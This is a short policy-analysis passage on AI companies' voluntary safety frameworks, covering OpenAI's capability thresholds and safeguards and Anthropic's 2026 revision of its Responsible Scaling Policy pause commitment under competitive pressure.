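AI developers have also written rules for themselves, which usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "high" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

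A threshold like this restricts use only if the company chooses safeguards that restrict use. OpenAI can respond by limiting access, training the model to refuse requests, monitoring use, or some combination of these. For GPT-6 Astra, it chose a combination. Reserving the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers was a deployment limit, but monitoring the wider release was not.

Capability thresholds also depend on inspection. If a company's tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the company won't apply the safeguards the model needs. The EU's bans avoid this weakness because they apply to a use regardless of how capable the system is. But thresholds let a company restrict a weak model less tightly than a dangerous one.

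In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards hadn't kept up. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

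The change is defensible because, if Anthropic paused alone, its customers could move to a less careful developer and might be no safer. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is most intense. If every developer adopted it, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, and in a close race none would be obliged to stop. The public would still learn about the dangers from risk reports, but those reports don't restrict anyone's use of a model.
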